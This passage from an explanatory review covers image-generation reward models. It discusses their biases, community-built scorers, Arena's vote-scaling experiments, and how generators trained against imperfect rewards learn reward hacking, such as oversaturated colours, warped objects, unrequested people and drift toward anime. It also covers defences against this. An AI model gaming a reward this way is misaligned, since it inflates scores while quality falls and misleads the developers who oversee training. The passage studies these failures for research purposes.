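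Their best-known example is Edvard Munch's *The Scream*. HPSv3 gives it 5.23, while typical "high-aesthetic" generated pictures score around 10 to 15. In the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula, a five-point lead would mean that a person picks the generated picture 99% of the time. But the training pairs compare pictures for the same prompt, so the gap between *The Scream* and pictures of other subjects has no clear meaning. The example does show that HPSv3 doesn't measure artistic importance, which its developers never asked voters to judge.

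Guo and colleagues also report better evidence, from tests in which both pictures are judged against the same prompt. They took 300 ordinary captions and used a language model to rewrite them to request two to four traits that people usually dislike, such as poor lighting or warped objects. Generators made one picture from each version of a caption. The researchers then tested whether each scorer picked the picture that better fitted the rewritten prompt. The correct answers came from a large vision-language model and closely matched human ratings (a weighted kappa of 0.80).

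HPSv3 chose the correct picture only 38.1% of the time and HPSv2.1 56.5%. ImageReward was right 76.2% of the time, although BLIP, the model it was built on, reached 96.5%. PickScore was right 85.1% of the time, about as often as GPT-5. The bias is severe in both HPS models and much weaker in PickScore. That may be because the Pick-a-Pic users whose choices PickScore was trained on were judging pictures for their own prompts and cared whether they got what they asked for.

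This test measures a scorer's bias for or against odd pictures better than it measures understanding. The published statistics for most of the scorers imply that the odder picture, made from the rewritten prompt, was correct in about 90% of pairs or more, so a scorer that always chose it would have done very well. BLIP's result therefore shows mainly that it is not biased against odd pictures.

In a narrower test, Guo and colleagues generated happy faces and edited only the emotion, making them look angry, afraid or sad. When the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 scored the angry face above the happy one only 19% of the time. It scored the matching face higher 32% of the time for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP did so 96% of the time for anger, 79% for fear and 95% for sadness.

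To test real photographs, the researchers used the competition pictures that LAION's predictor had been trained on. With the help of language models, they found 2,928 that appeared to use blur, grain or extreme exposure on purpose, and generated a clean picture of the same content for each. HPSv3 scored the clean pictures 5.9 points higher on average, even though the prompt asked for the effect. Some of the photographers may not have intended the effect, but the clean pictures still didn't follow the prompt.

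Some generators have the same fault. DanceFlux is a version of the open generator Flux trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores. In about 64% of cases, its picture from the rewritten prompt showed the requested traits no better than its picture from the ordinary caption.

### What a vote for the average shows

One can reply that average taste exists and that a product has to please most of its users. Guo and colleagues accept that a population has an average preference, and they say that reward models that follow it work as their developers intended. Earlier results support the reply. People clearly preferred Emu's pictures after Meta fine-tuned it on specialists' choices. In the follow-up to DesignPref, other people's votes predicted a new person's choices better than chance, and asking about that person's own taste improved the predictions little.

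Those results concern requests that leave the style open or ask for a conventional one. They justify a default, but give little evidence of what people want when they explicitly ask for a dark, grainy picture. Guo and colleagues' tests cover that case, but a language model wrote the prompts, so the tests don't show how often people make such requests. If such requests are rare, a scorer with HPSv3's bias could still please most users while failing a few completely.

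The two positions are compatible if average taste applies only to what the prompt leaves unspecified. Guo and colleagues say that Google's image generator, Nano Banana, and OpenAI's GPT-Image already produce both conventional and deliberately ugly pictures well, so a generator can be good at one without being worse at the other. In their conference poster, Guo, Qian and colleagues call for more diverse annotators and for letting users control how strongly a generator follows general preferences.

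Their objection also applies to how HPSv3's developers used experts. The developers admitted only annotators who usually agreed with artists, then trained only on pairs with very high agreement, which removed much of the disagreement that would have shown unusual tastes. Hiring more artists and filtering their votes the same way would strengthen the bias. For requests like those in the tests, a developer could instead check separately whether the picture shows what the prompt asked for, which requires no expert.

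### Knowledge that belongs to a community

Ordinary judges sometimes lack the knowledge to tell whether a picture is accurate. Most people can see whether a photograph is grainy, but few outside the Indian state of Kerala would know whether a generator has correctly drawn a Chundan Vallam, a long snake boat used in festival races. Using annotators from anywhere in India would not solve this, since people in neighbouring Tamil Nadu don't usually know the boat either.

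Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, tried to write such knowledge down. In hour-long online workshops, members of three groups explained how pictures should and should not show objects they knew. Residents of Kerala discussed the boat and the white-and-gold Kasavu saree; residents of Tamil Nadu discussed Pallanguzhi, a board game, and the Mridangam, a drum; and blind and low-vision people in the United Kingdom discussed the guide cane and the braille notetaker. The researchers turned their answers into rubrics, or lists of explicit criteria, and explored whether a vision-language judge could apply them.

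Written criteria did not always convey the community's knowledge, because annotators from outside it sometimes misread them. A criterion about the shape of a boat's stern, for example, means little to someone who has never seen the boat. This complicates Castello Branco's suggestion that developers save experts' time by turning some of the experts' checks into rules. A rule about a brand's colours needs no interpretation, but other rules may work only when an expert applies them. Johnson and colleagues could rely on team members from the three communities, but most developers of generators would have to find such people.

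*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes a method that learns from examples instead of written criteria. The researchers worked with three organisations, which represent people with vision impairments in Kenya, people of short stature in Kenya and little people in the United States. Each had already assembled 400 photographs showing how its members wanted to be seen. For example, the Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments wants pictures to show a braille display correctly and to show blind students in education and at work.

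For each community, the researchers took 100 descriptions from the library and used three generators to make a picture from each. A community lead, whom the organisation had chosen to speak for it, rated the pictures from 1 to 5, although one of the three communities did not supply all 300 ratings. The researchers then trained a small vision-language model, Phi-4-Multimodal, on the ratings and tested it on 90 to 120 pictures made from new prompts. The table gives Kendall's tau between each scorer's ranking and the lead's ratings. LLaVAScore uses a vision-language model to score how well a picture matches its prompt.

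| Scorer | Vision impairment, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Little people, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| HPSv2 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| LLaVAScore | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Phi-4 before training | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Community scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

General scorers were poor at predicting what these communities wanted, and HPSv2's ranking for people of short stature in Kenya was almost unrelated to the lead's ranking. Training on the ratings clearly improved Phi-4 in all three cases. The trained scorers also scored higher than LLaVAScore each time, but with so few test pictures, none of the three differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

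The researchers also used the scorers to filter pictures, keeping those with a predicted rating of at least 4. Before training, Phi-4 kept 95% to 100% of the pictures that the leads had rated 1 or 2. The community scorers kept 20% to 50% of those pictures and 69% to 90% of the ones rated 4 or 5. These scorers may not work on pictures with deformed bodies, because the researchers removed such pictures beforehand to spare the leads.

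The scorer's performance levelled off at around 300 ratings, which would take five hours at a minute each. The researchers found it unreliable for the community that supplied fewer. Choosing and describing 400 photographs, and agreeing within the community on what they should show, probably took far longer than the rating. Few people have the relevant knowledge in these cases, but a developer doesn't need many hours of their time once the community has agreed on what it wants.

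The researchers deliberately relied on one lead per community, because the leads had consulted other members before rating anything. But one person's ratings still vary partly by chance. In the Kenyan group with vision impairments, where the researchers could compare a lead's repeated ratings, consistency was only moderate (weighted kappa 0.54). More ratings from the same lead would reduce the effect of chance, but they would not reveal a personal leaning that the rest of the community doesn't share. A few other members could reveal it by independently rating some of the same pictures.

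## What happens when a generator is optimised against an imperfect reward

Researchers usually test a judge on a fixed set of pictures, but in post-training the generator changes its pictures in response to the judge's scores. If the judge overrates some kind of picture, the generator learns to produce more of it, however rare it was in the test set.

In *GDRO* (2026), a generator trained on a text-recognition reward made its lettering larger and straighter, which helped the recognition program read it. The reward reached its maximum of 1.0, but the lettering dominated the picture, which lost detail and matched its prompt less well. Scores from UnifiedReward, another automatic judge, reflected this decline.

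### Why selection favours the judge's mistakes

An invented example shows how a fairly accurate judge can fail in this way. Suppose the true quality of a generator's pictures follows a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge's score is the true quality plus a random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This judge ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, about the same share as Gemini 3 Pro did in Multimodal RewardBench 2.

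Now suppose that one picture in 1,000 has a fault that the judge mistakes for a merit. Its true quality is 2, but the judge gives it 12. About 0.2% of random pairs include such a picture, so the judge's accuracy falls by less than 0.2 percentage points, a drop that an ordinary test would miss. The table shows the results when the judge picks the highest-scoring picture from groups of different sizes.

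| Pictures in the group | Chance of an overrated picture in the group | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality | True quality without overrated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 7.2 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 10% | 8.9 | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 11.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 12.0 | 2.0 | 7.7 |

Random errors alone do little harm. They inflate the winning picture's score, but its quality keeps rising with more pictures to choose from (last column). Rare large errors ruin the result. With these errors, the judge is still useful when choosing from 100 pictures, but its choice from 1,000 is worse than a random picture. The score rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the score sees steady progress.

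Post-training has an effect similar to picking one picture from 10,000. Each update makes high-scoring pictures more likely, so a fault that appeared once in 1,000 pictures can become common after enough updates. Training can also lead the generator to make pictures it would almost never have made before. A judge's accuracy on ordinary pairs is therefore a poor guide to how long a developer can safely train on its scores. This may be why Lian and colleagues' two versions of SoliReward had such different effects on a generator despite having almost the same accuracy.

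### Four rewards and their faults

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* compares what different rewards do to the same generator. One of its four authors also works for Arena. The team trained Janus-Pro, an open image generator, for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards:

- HPS, the scorer trained on general human preferences
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the requested objects
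- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO together

Training on HPS raised preference and aesthetic scores, but the colours became unrealistically strong and the pictures matched their prompts less well. Soon after step 1,200, the measurements began to collapse. Training on Grounding DINO and ORM made the generator draw the requested objects more reliably, but the scenes were simple and had little variety, and preference and aesthetic scores fell. The combined reward produced steadier, more moderate gains in both these scores and prompt matching, though the colours were still too strong.

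All four rewards also led to pictures with structural flaws, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, the researchers collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one intact picture and one that people had marked as having such a flaw, and checked which picture each scorer rated higher.

| Scorer | Sound picture higher | Tie | Damaged picture higher |
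|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |

HPS was little better than chance at picking the undamaged picture, and the aesthetic score was higher for the damaged one more often than not. Grounding DINO usually scored the undamaged picture higher when its two scores differed, but they were tied in 143 of the 202 pairs. The detector can give a tennis racket the maximum score even if its frame is bent.

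These counts help explain why combining rewards achieved so little. When the detector's scores tie, the combined reward depends entirely on HPS, whose accuracy on these pairs is close to chance. Adding rewards together removes a fault only if at least one of them responds to it. The detector can stop the generator from leaving out objects to raise its HPS score, but neither scorer reliably penalises broken objects.

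The damage also depended on the generator. The team tested two sizes of Janus-Pro on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o rates pictures. The table gives the realism ratings with and without ArtifactReward, an additional reward the team designed to penalise artefacts.

| Training reward | Small model | Small model with ArtifactReward | Large model | Large model with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
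| None | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

All four original rewards made the small model more realistic by this measure, despite the artefacts. The large model started out better, and training on HPS or on the detector alone made it less realistic. Two sizes of one generator are not enough to show a trend, but the result is what one would expect if a crude reward can still improve a weak generator but does little for a stronger one.

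### What about 200 labelled pictures achieved

ArtifactReward uses an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and changes only the question. The first version asked whether the picture had any artefacts that looked unrealistic. An automatic procedure then tried the question on about 200 labelled pictures, collected the ones the model got wrong, and had a language model revise the wording in response. It kept the wordings that worked best and repeated the process. The final question mentions specific signs, such as irregular lighting and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic effects. The reward is

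R = p(no) / [p(yes) + p(no)]

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities the model gives to each answer. If it gives "yes" 0.2 and "no" 0.6, the reward is 0.75.

ArtifactReward scored the undamaged picture higher in 161 of the 202 pairs and the damaged one higher in 39, with two ties. Adding it to the training reward improved GPT-4o's realism ratings in every row of the table above. With HPS, the small model's aesthetic rating fell from 0.612 to 0.547, which the researchers attribute to less exaggerated colour.

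At ten seconds each, 200 labels take about half an hour, and most people can recognise a duplicated arm. HPSv2, trained on nearly 800,000 human choices, could barely distinguish damaged pictures from sound ones. A few labels aimed at the right fault therefore seem to have achieved what a very large number of general judgements had not. This fits the idea that reward models fail on these pictures because voters saw too few of them or were not asked about the fault directly.

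The half hour doesn't include the work of first looking through the trained generators' pictures and noticing what was wrong with them. The labels also went to a model that could probably detect many of the distortions already and mainly needed a better question. The study gives no accuracy for the first wording, so it's unclear how much the labels added. The judges in TASTE did little better than guessing on typographic craft, so a model may lack the ability there, and a developer would then have to teach it the distinction with many more examples.

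The study doesn't report whether the 202 test pairs were separate from the pictures used to tune the question, so the 80% accuracy may be too high. Only automatic judges rated the trained generators. ArtifactReward still ranks the damaged picture higher in about a fifth of pairs, so longer training could teach a generator to make the kinds of artefact the reward misses.

### Unrequested people and a drift towards animation

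In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a reward model from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Most generators work on a compressed version of a picture, called its latent representation, and convert it to pixels only at the end. This reward model scores the latent representation directly, which roughly halved the memory needed for a training step compared with HPSv3, another reward model. After training on about 800,000 human comparisons, it correctly predicted an average of 71.5% of human choices across four test sets, compared with 74.8% for HPSv3.

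The team then trained a generator on this reward and tracked PickScore, which wasn't used in training. Both rose at first. Later PickScore stopped rising or fell, while the reward levelled off or fluctuated. By then the generator sometimes added people when the prompt didn't mention any, because the reward model tended to score pictures of people higher. It also drifted towards anime and illustration when the prompt didn't ask for a photograph.

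Liu, Yang and colleagues don't give the step at which PickScore started to fall. Their examples of both faults come from step 780, and in an experiment of only 150 steps with another training method, PickScore was still rising with the reward. A developer could stop training when a held-out score like this starts to fall, but the warning is only as reliable as the score. PickScore is another reward model trained on public choices. If it also gives higher scores to pictures with people in them, its score will keep rising for a while after the generator starts adding people.

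Noticing an unrequested person takes no expertise, but an ordinary checklist could miss one because its questions are written from the prompt. The questions cover whether the lighthouse is there, but not whether a stranger is standing in front of it. To catch such additions, someone has to look at the pictures without knowing which fault to expect, or a developer has to use a method like FIRM-Video's, which first lists what the output contains.

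### Penalties for moving away from the starting model

The usual defence against reward hacking is to subtract a penalty from the reward, weighted by β, for drifting from the original generator. Liu, Yang and colleagues report that this penalty and limits on the size of each update delay hacking, but they give no figures. The uniformly pale pictures in Zhang and Liu's experiments came from a version trained without the penalty.

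In the invented example, training that maximises the average score minus the penalty should, if it runs to completion, multiply each picture's original probability by exp(score/β) and then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. A smaller β means a weaker penalty.

| β | Share of overrated pictures after training | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 5.4 |
| 1 | 29% | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 2.2 |

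The average quality was 5 before training. A strong penalty keeps the overrated pictures rare and allows a small improvement. Halving the penalty makes the generator slightly worse than before training, and halving it again ruins the generator. Without any overrated pictures, the weakest penalty would have given the best result, an average of 7.0.

The penalty applies equally to good and bad changes, so it limits improvement as well as hacking. A developer can't use the scores to choose the penalty weight β, because the average score is highest where the quality is lowest. Someone has to compare pictures from generators trained with different values of β. This takes far less human time than labelling a training set, but it must be repeated whenever the reward or the generator changes.

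### Several rewards and a limit for each prompt

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, tested combined rewards on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo. They used CLIP, HPS and two scores Ba's team had developed earlier: ICT, which measures how well the picture matches the prompt, and HP, which rates the picture alone. Training only on CLIP for 400 steps raised the CLIP score by 7.3% but lowered HPS by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%.

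Training on an equally weighted sum of the four rewards mainly improved HPS. The trained generator beat the original on HPS for 83% of prompts, but on each of the other three scores for only 47% to 52%. HPS had also dominated the combined reward in the Janus-Pro experiments. A generator can increase the sum fastest by improving whichever score is easiest to raise, so the developer's weights may have little to do with what it learns.

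Ba and colleagues argue that a deeper problem is using one target for all prompts. A plain white cup may never score as high as a dragon over a burning city, however well the generator draws it. Ordinary training minimises C − R, where R is the reward and C is a constant shared by all prompts. Changing C would not alter the direction of training, which always tries to raise the score. Once the cup is as good as it can be, only a mistake by the judge can raise its score further.

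The method sets a separate target for each prompt. Before training, the generator makes 50 pictures per prompt, and the reward models score them all. The method drops a picture if another scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. The remaining pictures form the Pareto frontier. For example, if A scores 0.9 and 0.6 on two rewards, B scores 0.7 and 0.8, and C scores 0.6 and 0.5, then A and B form the frontier. Training then moves the scores of weaker pictures towards the frontier using optimal transport, which pairs two sets of points so that the total distance between them, here measured as squared distance, is as small as possible.

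In the invented example, a group of 50 pictures has only a 5% chance of including an overrated one, so most of these targets would not come from an overrated picture. But the method later relaxes the limit. During training, GPT-4o checks pictures for early signs of hacking. When it finds them, the method drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier version of the generator. Once CLIP and HPS had been dropped, the method could set new, higher targets for ICT and HP from the best pictures made during training. Ba and colleagues consider these two safe because they predict human choices more accurately, at 88% compared with 73% for HPS. Part of that lead comes from the team's own dataset of detailed pictures, which favoured its scorers.

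This is one of the few defences that people have tested. Ten annotators compared pictures for 300 prompts, judging both appeal and faithfulness to the prompt.

| Compared with | Share preferring the new method |
|---|---|
| The original generator | 76% |
| Training on a weighted sum of the four rewards | 80% |
| Averaging four generators, each trained on one reward | 74% |
| Training on HPS alone | 74% |
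| Training on HP alone | 61% |

The annotators preferred the new method over the weighted sum slightly more often than over the original generator. Training on the weighted sum therefore probably didn't make the pictures look better to people, even though most of them scored higher on HPS. This is stronger evidence against simply adding rewards together than any comparison of automatic scores.

The test is weaker evidence about prompt-specific limits. Training on HP alone came closest to the full method, so much of the improvement may come from using that reward. The published percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 93, which suggests that each is based on 93 comparisons rather than 300 or more. The result against HP alone, 57 out of 93, is only just outside what chance would often produce. The paper calls its judges "human experts" in one place and annotators in another, but doesn't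 describe their expertise.

### Smoothing the reward

Kim and Sim compare reward hacking to an adversarial attack, in which changes too small to see cause a classifier to mislabel a picture. Some training methods calculate which changes to the pixels would raise the reward fastest, then adjust the generator to produce them. If the reward model reacts strongly to tiny changes, the generator can learn to make those changes instead of better pictures.

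Their defence is to reward a picture according to the lowest score within a small distance of it:

r′(x) = min r(x + d), for all changes d no larger than ρ

Suppose picture A scores 9, but a barely visible change can lower its score to 5, while picture B scores 8 and no such change lowers its score below 7.5. Ordinary training favours A, but training on the smoothed reward favours B. Checking every change would take too long, so the method takes one small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. It does the same with the generator's internal settings, so that a slightly altered generator must also score well.

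While training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2, Kim and Sim measured how far small changes could lower the reward. The larger this drop, the lower the pictures scored on PickScore (a correlation of −0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). The drop and the scores may simply have changed as training went on, so the correlation doesn't show that one caused the other.

The experiments on smoothing the reward as a defence are more persuasive, at least for the older generator. With a training method called AlignProp, PickScore fell from 20.55 to 20.21 without smoothing and rose to 21.53 with it. For the newer Stable Diffusion 3, two training methods lowered PickScore from 22.40 to 22.37 and 22.33 without smoothing, and both reached 22.41 with it. Smoothing therefore prevented a small loss on that score but produced no noticeable gain, though ImageReward did rise. Seventeen people also compared pictures and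 generally preferred those from the smoothed reward, but Kim and Sim say this study was too small for firm conclusions.

Smoothing can help only when a tiny change to the image would remove the undeserved score. Slightly changing the pixels does not remove an unrequested person or correct an oversaturated sky. A reward model that overrates such an image will also overrate slightly altered versions of it, so even the lowest score among them is too high.

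### Fitting the reward to the generator

A reward model may also fail because its training examples look unlike the generator's output. *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation* (Weng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in training that strengthens a single attribute of the output, such as an oil-painting style or a muscular build. The reward model learns from real pictures labelled as having or lacking the attribute.

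To choose suitable examples, they had the generator make pairs of pictures from the same noise, one with the attribute in the prompt and one without. They then found which labelled pictures were closest to each group and controlled how often the reward model saw them in training. They also added pictures that resembled the positive examples in everything but the attribute, because a reward model for muscular builds might otherwise learn to reward pictures of gyms.

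The next table compares the fitted reward with one trained on the same kind of real data but without this selection. The team trained a separate scorer to measure attribute strength, which is given as a percentile.

| Attribute | Measure | Before training | Ordinary reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muscular build | Attribute strength | 51.8 | 57.3 | 62.9 |
| Muscular build | HPSv3 | 9.47 | 9.34 | 9.55 |
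| Oil painting | Attribute strength | 51.3 | 74.5 | 76.1 |
| Oil painting | HPSv3 | 10.82 | 9.79 | 10.15 |

The fitted reward strengthened both attributes more than the ordinary reward did. It also avoided the fall in HPSv3 score for muscular builds and made the fall for oil paintings about a third smaller. No person judged these pictures, and HPSv3 is a doubtful measure of the oil paintings' quality because it is biased against unusual styles even when the prompt asks for them. Some of the fall in their score may only mean that they look more like paintings.

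Weng and colleagues also cap the reward, so that the generator gains little by exaggerating the attribute. They replace the score R with

B = −η · ln[1 + exp((T − R)/η)]

where T is a target taken from the scores of real pictures with the attribute, and η controls how gradually the reward flattens. With T = 5 and η = 1, an extra point of score is worth about 0.95 when R is 2, half a point when R is 5, and only 0.05 when R is 8. Ordinary group relative policy optimisation would undo much of this, because dividing by the spread within each group magnifies small differences again. The method therefore divides by a fixed number during each stage of training. The team reports a better balance between the attribute and general quality with the cap, again on automatic measures.

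A cap based on real pictures limits how much reward the generator can gain from a mistake in the reward model, but it doesn't correct the mistake. The reward model also stays the same during training, so it may suit the generator's outputs less well as they change. A developer could generate new pairs with the updated generator and use them to select again from the same labelled pictures, without new human labels. That would help with faults the labels already cover, but people would still have to notice a new kind of fault before they could label it.

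## Whether more human judgement still improves the generator

If a shortage of human judgement limits generators, training on more of it should improve them. The direct test is to train reward models on different numbers of judgements, use each to train the same generator, and compare the results. Ban and colleagues did this at Arena with up to 5.6 million votes. The voters were ordinary users, so the test covers the quantity of judgement but not the expertise behind it.

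### How Arena trained its generators

The votes date from April 2025 to June 2026 and cover pictures from more than 100 generators. After removing careless voters and poor prompts, the team trained a reward model to predict the remaining votes, starting from Qwen3.6-27B, an open vision-language model. During training, they slightly changed the pictures' colours and added noise so that the model would depend less on such superficial features.

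They then trained FLUX.2-dev, an open generator with 32 billion parameters, on this reward alone. The predicted preference kept rising, but the automatic judge's scores for how well the generator followed its prompts kept falling. With a single overall score, a more attractive picture can make up for a missing object.

The team therefore added two checklists, which a second copy of Qwen3.6-27B answers for every picture. The faithfulness checklist follows Cho and colleagues' method and has about 18 questions per prompt, or 182,000 for the 10,000 training prompts. The constraint checklist covers whether the picture contains anything the user didn't want. For some prompts it includes a general question about prominent objects that nobody requested, which could catch people like those that Liu, Yang and colleagues' generator began to add.

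However, users sometimes welcome additions. Someone who asks for a country road in an Impressionist style may like it if the generator adds flowers. A language model therefore sorted the prompts by how strictly the user seemed to mean them, and the constraint checklist counts only for the 31% it labelled strict. Two of the researchers labelled 400 other prompts and agreed with the model about whether a prompt was strict 89.5% of the time.

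The three rewards have different scales, so the team converts each one to z = (r − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation in the current batch of pictures. The total is then

R = z(preference) + z(faithfulness) + g · z(constraint)

where g is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for the others.

After a first round of training, the team examined 205 pictures on which the trained generator had failed and found two recurring faults. The generator added unrequested, garbled lettering, and it tended towards a photographic look when the prompt specified another style, such as a storybook illustration. The team wrote a question to detect each fault and used these detectors as a veto when training a second generator. If a detector finds its fault, any positive preference score becomes zero. For example, a picture that scores 1.5 for preference, 0.4 for faithfulness and −0.2 for constraint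 on a strict prompt has a total of 1.7, but garbled lettering would reduce that to 0.2.

The veto doesn't raise the reward for a picture without the fault, so the generator can't increase its reward just by passing the detector's check. When the team instead added the detectors' verdicts to the reward as a fourth term, the generator beat the original in only 52.6% of comparisons, compared with 63.5% with the veto.

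In the last step, the team averaged the changes that the two rounds had made to the original generator, without further training. The versions from the two rounds had similar overall results but often failed on different prompts. One clearly lost to the original on 204 of 1,000 prompts and the other on 234, but only 92 prompts were in both groups.

### What more votes added

For the scaling test, the team saved the reward model at four points in its training and used each version, together with both checklists, to train FLUX.2-dev. Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared each trained generator's pictures with the original's on 1,000 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders. The number of updates in the table is calculated from the batch size of about 1,030 votes.

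| Votes the reward model had seen | Updates to the reward model | Trained generator's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 | 53.7% |
| 100,000 | about 100 | 60.7% |
| 500,000 | about 480 | 61.1% |
| 5.6 million | about 5,400 | 64.2% |

Ban and colleagues conclude that more preference data gives consistent gains. The win rate rose by an average of 3.8 points for each tenfold increase in votes, but the first extra 90,000 votes added 7.0 points, while the last 5.1 million added 3.1.

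Even the early gain may come from more training rather than more votes, because the test increased both together. The reward model was trained on each vote once, so the version with 10,000 votes had only about ten updates. A developer with just 10,000 votes could train on them several times, and might get a much better reward model than this one.

The later gains are small enough to be partly luck. In the study's main results, the 95% intervals extend about 2.5 points either way, so 60.7% and 61.1% are indistinguishable and the rise from 61.1% to 64.2% is uncertain. These intervals account only for the choice of prompts. The team trained each generator once because training takes so much computing, and another run with different random numbers might have given different results. They also chose the best of five saved versions of each generator using the same 1,000 prompts they used to measure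 the win rates, which makes every win rate somewhat too high.

### Votes compared with the design of the reward

The next table gives percentage win rates over the original FLUX.2-dev for different rewards. GPT-5.4 judged the same pictures as a check. The team also repeated each experiment with PickScore in place of the reward model trained on Arena's votes.

| Reward used in training | Arena votes, Gemini judging | PickScore, Gemini judging | Arena votes, GPT-5.4 judging | PickScore, GPT-5.4 judging |
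|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference alone | 50.7 | 46.1 | 41.7 | 51.7 |
| With the faithfulness checklist | 58.9 | 57.7 | 55.7 | 53.7 |
| With both checklists | 64.2 | 58.1 | 56.1 | 61.1 |
| With both checklists and the veto | 63.5 | 57.1 | 56.7 | 58.5 |
| Average of the last two generators | 66.0 | 62.6 | 57.2 | 62.3 |

Adding both checklists to the preference reward raised the win rate by 13.5 points in the first column and by 9 to 14 points in the others. The 13.5-point gain is larger than the 10.5 points gained across the whole range of the scaling test, and the win rate rose with either preference reward and either judge. The checklists took very little human judgement, because language models wrote the questions and the researchers labelled 400 prompts only as a check.

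The benefit of Arena's votes over PickScore is less certain. With both checklists, the model trained on Arena's votes leads by 6.1 points with Gemini as the judge and trails by 5.0 with GPT-5.4. The same reversal occurs in every row except the second. Whether millions of newer votes are better than an older public scorer can therefore depend on the judge, so a scaling curve from one judge is weak evidence that more votes help. The team published no curve with GPT-5.4 as the judge.

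The checklists can't fully replace votes. A generator trained on the faithfulness checklist alone won only 36.6% of comparisons, because its pictures lost detail and left out requested styles and scenery. Adding the constraint checklist and the reward model trained on 10,000 votes raised the win rate to 53.7%. The added checklist may account for some of that gain, but the comparison suggests that a small number of votes may help a lot. With all 5.6 million votes and no checklist, the win rate was only 50.7%.

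Some of the checklists' apparent advantage may come from the judges. The instructions for Gemini and GPT-5.4 list faithfulness to the prompt as the first criterion, which the first checklist also rewards. In Parthasarathy and colleagues' study, people's overall ratings were only weakly related to whether every requested object was present, so human voters might see a smaller improvement. The gain also depends on the prompts. On 791 simpler prompts from Multimodal RewardBench 2, adding the checklists raised the win rate only from 52.7% to 56.3%.

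More prompts did not always help either. A generator trained on 100,000 unfiltered prompts scored 3.6 points lower than one trained on 10,000 prompts that a language model had selected for being clear, detailed and in English. With PickScore as the preference reward, the full recipe reached 61.5% when trained on a public set of 1,000 prompts, close to the 62.6% it reached when trained on all 10,000.

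### What people voted for

Arena then put the trained generators on its public leaderboard, where users compare pictures without knowing which models made them. It converts these votes into scores on the Elo scale, on which a lead of d points corresponds to an expected win rate of

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The original FLUX.2-dev scored 1,133 and the final version 1,202. A 69-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.17)), or about 60%, in head-to-head comparisons. The published margins of error are 14 and 13 points, so the true rate is probably between 57% and 62%. This is good evidence that the recipe as a whole produces pictures that Arena's users like better.

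The leaderboard test doesn't show which part of the recipe was responsible, because it did not include generators trained with 10,000 or 500,000 votes, or one trained on votes without the checklists. The version from the first round of training had already reached 1,190, and the 12 points added by averaging are within the margin of error. The paper also doesn't specify whether the tested generators used the reward trained on Arena's votes or PickScore.

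The team tried the same reward on Ideogram 4, already the highest-ranked open generator, and added a text-recognition reward to protect its lettering. Training on only the votes and this lettering reward made the generator worse, with Gemini preferring the trained version in just 26.6% of comparisons. The faithfulness checklist raised this to 40.1% and the constraint checklist to 55.3%. On the leaderboard, the last version scored about 20 points higher than the original, with a combined margin of error of about 14 points. A 20-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 53%. The better generator gained less from the recipe and was harmed more by a poor reward, as had happened with the larger Janus-Pro model.

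### More labels from machines

*MSRL* (2026) calls the scarcity of high-quality human preferences about material with pictures a "critical bottleneck" for training reward models. It first teaches the reward model to reason about preferences from text alone, where data is plentiful, then from captions in place of pictures, and finally from the few human judgements of pictures.

Having machines label more pairs is a simpler remedy that has worked poorly in at least two cases. *DeDPO* (2026) kept about 1,200 high-quality labelled pairs fixed and added growing numbers of pairs labelled by a vision-language model. With ordinary direct preference optimisation, the generator's PickScore stayed between 21.69 and 21.82, and its results got worse with the largest number of machine labels. A version of the method that corrects for bias in the machine labels did better, so the extra pairs were still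 of some use.

Yuan and colleagues found a similar result in the first version of their inpainting study. As they added more pairs labelled by HPSv2, the trained models' scores kept rising on HPSv2 and three other automatic measures, but GPT-4's ratings fell markedly in the later stages. A generator trained on more labels from a biased scorer learns more of that bias.

Neither experiment increased the number of human labels, so neither shows that more of them would have kept helping. The results do show that "more preference data" can mean very different things, and that a developer can't reach the end of Arena's curve just by generating another five million labels by machine.

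### A larger reward model

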